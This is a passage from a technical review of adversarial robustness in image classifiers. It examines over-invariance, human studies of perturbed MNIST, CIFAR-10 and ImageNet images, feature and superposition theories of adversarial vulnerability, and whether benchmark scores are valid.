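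Rauter and colleagues also generated 500 examples with the automated attack to use in retraining, and asked ten people to label them. They concluded that the algorithm's default label, which is the label of the starting image, was not reliable. This fits the original study, where people relabelled only some of the automated examples. If all of them are given the old label, or all of them the new one, the dataset will contain many errors.

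This makes some later results hard to interpret. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022) automatically generated one example from each MNIST image and reported that an adversarially trained model classified 85.67% of them correctly. They mention no human labels. If "correctly" means matching the starting image's label, a high score is a sign of over-invariance, at least on the images that people would relabel. The figure can't be compared with the 0% to 58% that robust models scored in 2020.

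ABS did much better in a separate study of digits. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared nine MNIST models, including ABS and two adversarially trained networks. For each pair of models, they started from random noise and adjusted the image until one model assigned a high probability to, say, a 7 and a low probability to a 3, while the other did the reverse. At least one of the two models must be wrong about such an image, so the search works without assuming which perturbations keep the true label. Thirty people then judged 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits, and ABS predicted their judgements better than any other model.

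Yet ABS agreed with people on only 14% to 18% of the relabelled $\ell_\infty$ images, possibly because of how it compares classes. It scores a class partly by the squared difference between the image and that class's best reproduction of it. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.4 typically leaves a changed pixel 0.4 from its old value and 0.6 from its target, so by this measure the image is still closer to the old digit. A model can therefore match human judgement on one kind of unusual image but not another, and testing it on a single set of images is not enough to establish how well it matches people overall.

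Golan and colleagues also let people rate each digit separately from 0% to 100%, so an observer could report two digits in one image, or none. These ratings would suit the blended $\ell_\infty$ images better than a single label does, because they would distinguish an image that has become a clear 5 from one in which a 3 and a 5 are equally visible. Keeping the answer "3" is a much smaller error in the second case.

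The same failure appears in graph data. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph when an attacker adds or removes links. People can't easily tell by looking whether such an edit changes a node's true class, so the researchers used synthetic graphs from a known random process alongside real ones, and defined an attack that accounts for changes of meaning. For most nodes, the usual limits on edits allowed many graphs in which the node's true class had changed. Every network they assessed kept its prediction beyond the point where the true class changed, which they call over-robustness.

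## Why over-invariant models score well on test data

Zhang and colleagues' certified model did well on the MNIST test set, although it kept the old label on nearly every altered digit that people had relabelled. Labelling an image 3 after the 3 has been changed into a 5 is an error, but the test set contains few such images, if any, so these errors have little effect on accuracy. This partly explains the model's score, but not how a network can fit its training data at such a large perturbation budget, or why its stability extends to digits outside the training set.

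### Space between the training examples

To have zero robust error on its training data, a model must assign each training image's label to every point within ε of that image. If two images with different labels were 2ε or less apart, their midpoint would be within ε of both, and the model would have to give it two labels, which is impossible. Training images with different labels must therefore be more than 2ε apart.

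Tramèr and colleagues state a weaker condition, that no two such images lie within ε of each other, which is necessary, as they say, but not sufficient. In the earlier example with two numbers, the two groups of data lay 1.2 apart, so a budget of 0.9 meets the weaker condition even though no classifier could satisfy it. The real limit is 0.6, which is still twice the label-changing distance of the positive examples.

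On MNIST, a budget of 0.4 requires images of different digits to be more than 0.8 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Most pairs meet this requirement because nearly every pixel is either black or white. Two different digits usually have at least one pixel that is white in one and black in the other, and a single such pixel makes the distance close to 1. Measurements of class separation can identify the exceptions, but a few close pairs would cause only a few errors.

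A perturbation budget can be large enough to change an image's true label and still small enough for a model to fit the training data, provided the dataset leaves out images that people would label. MNIST leaves out such images because its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues call this cleaning sanitisation, and point out that even an infinite supply of such digits might not include the altered ones they created. The test digits were cleaned in the same way, so the test set is missing the same kinds of images, and a model's errors on them do not lower its test accuracy.

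The gaps explain why the errors go unnoticed, but not why the certificate covers most *test* digits. A network that had only memorised a ball around each training digit would not be stable around new ones. The certified network must therefore rely on a feature that training and test digits share, that predicts their labels, and that hardly changes within the perturbation budget, even when the perturbation is large enough to change the true label. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly-robust feature.

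Their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number presumably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8 across all the ways people write digits, with thick pens and thin ones. But in MNIST it predicts the class 8 fairly well, though they give no figure. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.4 barely changes this number, because it is too small to move a black or white pixel past 0.5. Someone could therefore edit an 8 into a 3 within this limit and leave the count almost unchanged.

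### A task with one true feature

Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a task in which they could study such features mathematically. Each input has $d+2$ numbers. A fair coin sets a hidden class $z$ to +1 or −1, and the numbers depend on it as follows:

$$x_1=\frac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=\begin{cases}+z & \text{with probability }\frac{1+1/k}{2}\\ -z & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad x_3,\dots,x_{d+2}\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt d},\,k\right).$$

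The last $d$ numbers are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance $k$. The oracle's label is the sign of $x_1$, so an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation below 0.5 never changes it and a larger one can.

The constant $k$ controls how well the other numbers predict the class. At $k=100$, which represents inputs in general, $x_2$ matches $z$ only 50.5% of the time, and the sign of the sum of the last $d$ numbers matches it 54% of the time. Sanitisation lowers $k$ to $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, $x_2$ matches $z$ 95.5% of the time and the sign does so 83% of the time. The oracle stays the same, but a model can now also predict the dataset's label from $x_2$ or from the sign of the sum. To represent labelling mistakes, the dataset's label differs from the oracle's with a small probability δ.

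Their Lemma 6 is about the most accurate classifier on this dataset. It agrees with the oracle at least $1-\delta$ of the time, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of order $d^{-1/2}$ reduces the agreement to zero. The proof takes this classifier to be a weighted sum that gives each of the last $d$ numbers a weight of order $1/\sqrt d$. If an attacker moves each of them by $c/\sqrt d$ in the harmful direction, the score changes by about

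$$d\times\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\times\frac{c}{\sqrt d}=c.$$

When $d$ is large, each number moves very little, but the total is enough to change the answer.

The lemma does not hold for the distribution as defined. The labelling mistakes are independent of the input, and $x_1$ reveals $z$ exactly, so the other numbers add no information about the label. The most accurate classifier is the sign of $x_1$, which no perturbation below 0.5 can change. Tramèr and colleagues introduced the label noise so that classifiers could not trivially learn the oracle's rule, but it doesn't prevent this. They mention in a footnote that $x_1$ could instead be hard to learn.

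A small change to the definition also repairs the lemma. Let the dataset's label be $z$ itself, and let $x_1$ have the wrong sign with probability $\delta$. The label still matches the oracle $1-\delta$ of the time, but the other numbers now help correct the errors in $x_1$, so the most accurate classifier uses them all. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\delta=0.01$ and $d=10{,}000$, moving each of the other numbers by about 0.052 changes this classifier's output on a typical input. That is roughly a tenth of the change needed to alter the oracle's label.

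The classifier in Lemma 7 outputs the sign of $x_2$. Since $x_2$ is always 1 or −1, this output stays the same under a perturbation of 0.99. The same perturbation can change the oracle's label, because moving $x_1$ by more than 0.5 is enough. An attacker can therefore make the classifier disagree with the oracle on every input, even though its robust accuracy on the dataset is high.

The lemma puts that accuracy above $1-\alpha/2$, or 95% for $\alpha=0.1$. Without label noise the exact figure is 95.5%, but the proof leaves the noise out. At $\delta=0.01$ the accuracy is

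$$0.9545\times0.99+0.0455\times0.01\approx 94.5\%,$$

just under the stated bound. The bound holds only if δ is at most $\alpha^2/2$, which here is 0.005. This is a minor slip, and the repaired version avoids it: the label there is $z$, which $x_2$ matches 95.5% of the time whatever the value of δ.

The table compares three classifiers on the repaired version, with the same values of α, δ and $d$. The last column shows how often each one still agrees with the oracle after the worst perturbation of size up to 0.99.

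| Classifier | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.99 | Agreement with oracle, ε = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign of $x_1$ | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Sign of $x_2$ | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

Ordinary training favours the most accurate classifier, which is too sensitive. With a perturbation budget of 0.1 or 0.4, the oracle's own rule has the highest robust accuracy of the three classifiers. At 0.99, the oracle's rule scores zero, and the over-invariant classifier, which relies on $x_2$, scores highest on this measure, which robust training optimises. Choosing it lowers ordinary accuracy by less than four points.

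This accounts for over-invariance when the budget is too large, but not for all of the MNIST results. Networks trained with a budget of 0.2 were already more likely than an undefended network to keep the old label on relabelled digits, but in the toy task the oracle's rule performs best at any budget below 0.5. The footnote about $x_1$ suggests an explanation. If the shape of a digit is harder to learn than some stable but superficial property, a network may learn that property instead, even at a safe budget. The lemmas don't cover this case because they compare classifiers without modelling how a network learns.

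### Features that are predictive but easy to disturb

The weak numbers in the toy task are an example of non-robust features, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used to explain excessive sensitivity. For them a feature is any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

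$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

Here δ is a perturbation and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful feature that fails the second test for every γ is non-robust.

These definitions refer to the dataset's labels, not the oracle. In the repaired toy task, the sign of $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.98 with the label, which falls to −1 under a perturbation of 0.99. The sign of $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.91, which doesn't change under the same perturbation. At that budget, the feature that determines the true label counts as non-robust and the irrelevant one counts as robust. We therefore can't infer whether a feature is meaningful from whether it is robust in this sense.

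Ilyas and colleagues tested their account with a dataset that looks mislabelled.

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier answers "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Label the image "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a new classifier on this set and test it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

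On CIFAR-10, the new classifier scored 63.3% with randomly chosen classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. With classes chosen by a fixed rule, such as always assigning dogs to the cat class, it scored 43.7%. The second result is stronger evidence because the visible content of those training images consistently points to the wrong class. The classifier must have learned something from the faint perturbations that also applies to ordinary photographs.

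Tramèr and colleagues present overly-robust features as the counterpart of non-robust features. The evidence for overly-robust features is less direct, because no one in that study isolated them and trained a new model on them. A provably stable model also works on test digits, and Tramèr and colleagues inferred from this that such features exist. The inference is sound, but it doesn't identify the features. The pixel count remains an illustration, much like the extra pixel that Jacobsen and colleagues planted in shiftMNIST.

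In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later questioned how real non-robust features are. They built datasets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, and trained networks on them with labels and by three methods that need no labels. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, this ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 when training used labels, but only 0.074 with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image similar features. For robust features, the ratios were 0.880 and 0.775. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

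Li and colleagues also questioned a companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who altered training images to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those images had produced a fairly robust classifier, but Li and colleagues found limited robustness when they tested with AutoAttack under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Filtering the data may therefore remove less of the vulnerability than it first appeared. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes an intermediate position, in which adversarial examples range from those that use features of the data to those that exploit "bugs" in a particular model.

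### Too many features in too few dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store features. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also activates others slightly. This interference is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active, but an attacker can activate many features so that their interference adds up. If fifty features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each of them by 0.1 raises the target by $50\times0.1\times0.1=0.5$.

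They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, which fits the theory. They could not change superposition directly in a real network, so the theory's most important claim, that superposition causes vulnerability, remains untested there.

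Gorton and Lewis can also explain the results on the mislabelled dataset. On their account, the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, and a new network can learn from those combinations, so that experiment cannot distinguish between the two theories. A better test is to keep the task the same and change only the compression.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task whose true label they could recompute after every perturbation. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, because every perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true label. Compressed networks were vulnerable on the same task, so superposition can be enough to cause this vulnerability,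 though they do not claim that it is always the cause. In transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap between classes predicted the structure of attacks well when they compressed the ten classes into two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly with ten dimensions (0.16).

The two theories are compatible, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines them. Its experiment used the same kind of small network but multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 small features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained network needed less superposition.

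Elimadi calls the small features non-robust, but the experiment defined them only by size. At 90% sparsity, the average attack budget is roughly 0.9 and an active small feature has a value of about 0.19, so an attacker could easily erase it or create a false one. The network kept the features that the attack could not overwhelm, whether or not they were meaningful. In Tramèr and colleagues' task, with a budget of 0.99, the same criterion would discard $x_1$, which has size 0.5, and keep $x_2$, which has size 1. Removing a feature to reduce excessive sensitivity makes the network invariant to it, which can make the network too invariant if that feature determines the true label.

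### When the background is harder to disturb than the object

Backgrounds in photographs are a plausible natural counterpart to $x_2$. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied linear regression with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only correlate with it. Adversarial training under an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ budget increased reliance on spurious features, because using more features forces the attacker to spread the budget more thinly. Under $\ell_\infty$, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount and doesn't have to divide the budget. Adversarial training then increased reliance on spurious features only if they were larger in scale than the core ones, as $x_2$ is in the toy task.

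They then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet models on pictures with swapped backgrounds. Replacing a background from the same class with a random one lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by 9.7% in relative terms, and that of a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 by 18.9%. The drop was larger than in ordinary models for nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models. The errors are not invariance-based examples, because these tests changed the background and kept the object. They do show greater reliance on the background, which would stay the same if someone replaced the object.

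In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues added a slight red or green tint to CIFAR-10 images so that the colour partly predicted the class. The better the tint predicted the class, the more accurate the model was under attack, as long as the test images were tinted too. An accidental correlation in the dataset can therefore raise the usual robustness score.

The effect depends on the data as well as the norm. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can reduce reliance on a spurious feature when its correlation with the label is only moderate. The same happened when the correlation was very strong, if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. They used artificial Gaussian data, so the result is a counterexample to a general rule but does not predict what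 will happen with photographs.

### Filling the gaps with altered copies

If superficial correlations in a dataset make over-invariance possible, breaking them should help. In the toy task, a trainer who knew that only $x_1$ mattered could randomise the other numbers in every training example. The sign of $x_2$ would then match the label only half the time, and robust training at 0.99 could no longer produce a model that appeared accurate. Data augmentation breaks such correlations by training on copies of each example, altered in ways the trainer knows to be harmless.

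Tramèr and colleagues tried it on MNIST with an attacker that slightly rotates and shifts a digit, then adds $\ell_\infty$ noise. In training, they sampled ten rotations and shifts of each digit, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and kept the most damaging result. At test time, they tried every allowed combination of rotation and shift, running 100 steps of PGD on each. For noise budgets of 0.25 and above, training converged only when they started the budget at 0.2 and raised it in steps of 0.05.

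Robust accuracy on shifted and rotated digits fell as the noise budget grew. This was expected, because shifting and rotating brings some digits closer to digits of other classes, and a robust model then has to give labels that people would reject. A low score on these digits is a useful sign that the budget is too large, which the usual test on centred digits does not provide.

This training improved agreement with people on relabelled digits, though at large budgets not to the level of an undefended network. The improvement may be partly due to the test itself, because the attack that produced those digits used rotated and shifted training images as its targets. Rotations and shifts preserve many superficial properties, including the number of bright pixels, so a network could still rely on them after this training. Stopping it from relying on the number of bright pixels would require copies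 with thicker and thinner strokes, and a trainer has to know about a shortcut before choosing copies that break it.

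## When small perturbations change what people see in photographs

The relabelled digits show that perturbations within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 or 0.4 can change what people see on MNIST. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about a tenth as large, so perturbations within it could still be too small to change what people see in photographs.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrated the problem with two ImageNet photographs but did not measure how common it is. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, changing the image by an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry, changing it by 22. Random noise of the same $\ell_2$ size leaves the bird and the crab recognisable, so a perturbation budget large enough to include the noise also includes these replacements. They expected the conflict between the two kinds of error to affect photographs, but thought it would not become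 apparent until researchers could train substantially robust models on them.

### Misleading people within a fixed budget

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested how far an attacker could mislead people without exceeding a perturbation budget. In each of two studies, they took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and made two altered versions of each by attacking Mądry and colleagues' robust network. Both attacks had the same budget, but one favoured images with a high structural similarity (SSIM) to the original and the other favoured images with a low one. SSIM is a score meant to match people's judgements of image quality. Each study had 99 participants, who each saw only one kind of image and chose labels from the ten classes. The table shows how often they chose the original label.

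| Budget | Unmodified | High-SSIM attack | Low-SSIM attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ of 0.1 (about 25/255) | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| $\ell_2$ of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |

An $\ell_2$ change of 6, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values, is about 28/255 per value, so the two budgets are similar in size. At 25/255, people still recognised most of the images from the first attack but only about a third of those from the second. Researchers who find the images from an ordinary attack recognisable have therefore learned little about the other images the budget allows.

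The $\ell_\infty$ budget was three times the customary 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues accept that a smaller one might be safe. Participants' average confidence in the $\ell_\infty$ study fell from 4.45 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, so many of the altered images had probably become hard to read without looking like something else. In a third study, on MNIST, hand edits to about 4.5% of the pixels reduced people's accuracy to 3%, but their confidence was still 4.19, so they seem to have clearly seen a different digit.

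Replacing the norm with structural similarity (SSIM) would not solve the problem. Sharif and colleagues found that two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it had an SSIM of only 0.77.

### Perturbations that look like the target class

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations made with ordinary and robust networks. (The conference version is called *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.) They used ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and crabs, and four versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

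The researchers ran PGD on each network in two ways. A disruption attack moves the network's prediction away from the correct class, and a targeted attack moves it towards a chosen wrong one. The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of the nine classes.

At an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, disruption attacks on the network trained at a budget of 3 made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original class. Targeted attacks on the same network led people to choose the intended class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Blending in part of a photograph from the target class didn't work at this budget either. The disruption results hardly changed across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

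A linear model helps explain why attacks on robust networks resemble the target class. Suppose its score for "dog" is $au+bv$, where $u$ measures the visible shape and $v$ a faint texture, and changing either by one unit moves the image the same $\ell_2$ distance. The most efficient attack changes $u$ and $v$ in the ratio $a:b$. For an ordinary model with $a=1$ and $b=10$, an attack of length 1 changes the texture by 0.995 and the shape by only 0.10, so people see little difference. Adversarial training reduces the model's reliance on features that a small perturbation can overwrite. If it lowers $b$ to 0.1, the most efficient attack changes the shape by 0.995 and the texture by 0.10, and the picture begins to look like a dog.

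This explains why the attack must change robust features, but not why people would use those same features. The number of bright pixels in a digit is a robust feature, but changing it does not turn a 3 into an 8. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues is evidence that, for photographs, robust networks and people rely on many of the same features.

Robust networks also share features with one another. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that an attack on one robust classifier can work well on robust classifiers with other architectures. Attacks can transfer poorly between a robust and an ordinary network even when both have the same architecture.

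Participants had to choose one of nine options and could not answer "none of these", so the 90% may include images in which they recognised nothing. The 60% is better evidence that they saw a new object, but people can also guess from superficial cues, for example by choosing "frog" because a picture has turned green.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the labels that networks gave to adversarial images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, then found that this agreement fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. In the study by Gaziv and colleagues, the ordinary network provides a partial control, because its perturbations did not steer people's answers even though the options were the same.

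### From large budgets to customary ones

A budget of 30 is also far larger than the $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 3 that Gaziv and colleagues say are typical of attack studies. They note that natural photographs are typically about 130 apart. They chose 30 because people can still recognize images with random noise of that size.

The usual ImageNet budget is an $\ell_\infty$ change of 4/255. In an image with 150,528 colour values, this allows an $\ell_2$ change of at most

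$$\frac{4}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 6.1.$$

The most effective network in the study needed an $\ell_2$ budget of about 9 before people chose the intended class more than 10% of the time. A budget of 4/255 allows an $\ell_2$ change of at most 6.1, so attacks of this kind would seldom turn a photograph into a chosen class. They might succeed more often at 8/255, which allows a change of up to 12.2. A better attack may also exist at either budget, because a network generated these perturbations and the study did not search everything that people might misread.

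Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested people on images perturbed with $\ell_\infty$ budgets between 2/255 and 16/255. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 participants, people compared two altered versions of the same photograph with no time limit. In one experiment, they might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and have to say which looked more like a cat.

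At 2/255, people chose the copy perturbed towards the class in question 52% of the time, reliably more than the 50% expected by chance. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that copy 85.3% of the time. The human bias grew with the perturbation budget, but even at 16/255 people made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered image.

These results show that people are slightly sensitive to the same patterns as networks, but not that the true label changes, because someone can find one omelette more catlike than another without mistaking either for a cat. In another experiment, participants chose images made with a transformer more often than images made with a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed edges in the photograph more closely, which suggests that people respond more to a perturbation when it alters visible structure.

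Attacks on more robust models can produce much more obvious changes. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a classifier that combines several resolutions of the same image, and shows an attack on it with a budget of 64/255 that visibly turns a bicycle into a snake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar effect at 8/255. People at a lecture classified an altered picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain, as such a model did. However, the audience chose from a limited set of classes, and two striking pictures are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

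### A predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 benchmark has risen more slowly in recent years. On RobustBench, the 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the best model at the end of 2020 scored 65.87%. By 2024 the best result was 73.71%, and the leader in Bunzel's 2026 survey has 75.28%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reported the 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether larger models and more data would eventually solve the benchmark, so they trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images from generative models. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images. A lower FID means a closer match, and 0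 would be a perfect one.

They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from the resources used to train it. With $N$ for the number of weights, $D$ for the number of training images and $q$ for the FID, their main fit is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends only on data quality and never falls below 0.48. A separate regression converts the loss into accuracy under a PGD attack:

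$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

For a network with 316 million weights, trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. They sum to 0.73, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71%. An infinitely large network with unlimited data of the same quality would still have a loss of 0.56, which corresponds to an accuracy of 84%. Perfect data would reduce the loss to 0.48 and raise the accuracy to 89.8%, hence the predicted plateau near 90%.

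The height of the plateau is uncertain. A second formula, which also fits the lowest-quality data, has a minimum loss of 0.52, which the same regression converts to a plateau of 87%. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the experiments. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as they used for their best network. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one way of training them, so a different method could have a different limit.

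Even so, the fit helped them get better results. According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher. Their best network was larger, with 366 million weights, and was trained on 500 million samples. It classified 93.68% of unmodified test images correctly.

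### The images that fooled the best network

A ceiling below 100% could mean the training method is inadequate, or some test images no longer match their labels. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack.

Three members of the research team classified the altered images and rated their confidence as high or low. They then classified the unmodified versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was the fourth rater for the altered images. The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid adversarial images, which made up 28% of the network's failures and 7.3% of the whole test set.

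In 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. One picture of a horse, for example, looked like a dog after it was perturbed. The benchmark still counted the network's answer as an error because it uses only the original label. In most of the other invalid images, people could not clearly make out any object.

The 284 images also limit what other models can score, because each one lies within 8/255 of a test image. A model that agreed with most of the raters on all 284 could score at most about 97.2%. A model with a perfect score would have to give all 284 a label that most of the raters rejected, so only over-invariant models can score above that limit. The true limit may be lower, since nobody has searched around every test image for label changes, but these images alone do not put it near 90%.

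### How robust people are on the same benchmark

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how accurately people would label the whole attacked test set. They assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. The three raters averaged about 64% on the other 2,629, which brings their estimated overall accuracy to 90.46%. GPT-4 correctly labeled 44% of those 2,629 images, so its estimated overall accuracy under the same assumption is 85.31%.

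The human estimate is very close to the 89.8% from the scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both. This support is weak because the human estimate depends heavily on how they made it, and three colleagues from one research group are a small and unrepresentative sample.

Some of the images were also difficult before anyone altered them. The network misclassified 6.3% of unmodified test images, so about 632 of its 2,629 failures required no attack. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. That means they misclassified about 11% of the originals if the drop is in percentage points, or about 15% if it is relative. Three to four of the 9.5 points of human error in the estimate would therefore have occurred without any perturbation.

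Other choices may make people look more robust than they are. Nobody checked the assumption that people would classify all of the 7,371 images correctly, and AutoAttack looked for perturbations that would fool the network, not people. In the study by Sharif and colleagues, changing the attack without changing the budget reduced people's accuracy from 79% to 36%. An attack designed for people might therefore lower the 90.46% considerably, even at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that the figure does not represent how people would perform if they were the target.

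The 7,371 unchecked images are also where over-invariance would appear. The network kept the original label on all of them and the benchmark counted this as correct, but it would be an error for any image where the perturbation had changed what people see. Because these images went unchecked, the study could find cases where the benchmark penalised a reasonable change of answer, but not cases where it rewarded a failure to change. A fair test for over-invariance in photographs would, like the digit study, choose perturbations that change people's answers, regardless of what the network does.

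### Scores without the invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark. This reduces it from 10,000 images to 9,273 and changes the scores as follows.

| | All images | Valid images only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises both the network's and people's scores by about six points, so the gap between them hardly changes, from 16.8 points to 17.0. The invalid images therefore explain part of why both scores fall short of 100%, but almost none of the gap.

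The new human score is partly circular. An image counts as invalid when the raters fail to give its original label, so removing invalid images was bound to raise the raters' average. The 96.46% could be an independent estimate only if a separate group of people judged which images are valid.

Removing an image also ignores whether the network's answer was reasonable. If we count the network as correct on the 284 images where it agreed with most of the people, and remove only the other invalid images, its score becomes 80.1%. This calculation is closer to error-region risk, which uses the true label of the altered image. It is still incomplete because it rechecks only the network's apparent failures.

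Which images become invalid also depends on the network under attack, so removing a fixed list of images would not suit every model. If attacks on the current leader made the same share of images invalid, correcting for them would raise its score from 75.28% to about 81%. The correction could be much smaller for a less robust network, because an attack can fool it with perturbations that people barely notice. The standard score may therefore understate progress most for the best models.

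Invalid images can occur in training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show the picture of the horse after the ten-step PGD attack they used in training, and it already looks like a mixture of a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would still label it "horse". This is their only example, so it isn't clear how much of the training data has the same problem.

### Checks on validity since 2024

Some later studies have tested their attacks on people before drawing conclusions about models. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this with an attack that places a geometric mask over the picture. Six people classified images from ten visually distinct ImageNet classes, with 25 images at each level of difficulty and no time limit. Their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every level. A model that misclassifies these images is making a real error, because people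 still find them easy to classify. Six participants are enough to detect a widespread problem, but 25 images per level could easily miss a problem that affects only a few percent of pictures, roughly the share of deceptive images on CIFAR-10.

Such checks are more necessary when an attack has no norm budget. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for having people evaluate these unrestricted adversarial examples.

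*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a larger survey, in which 330 people looked at bird photographs with perturbations of between 1/255 and 8/255 and said whether each image had been altered. They were not asked which bird it showed, so the survey does not measure whether the perturbations changed what they recognised. People may notice a perturbation and still recognise the bird, so a perturbation budget can be large enough to be noticeable without changing the label people would give.

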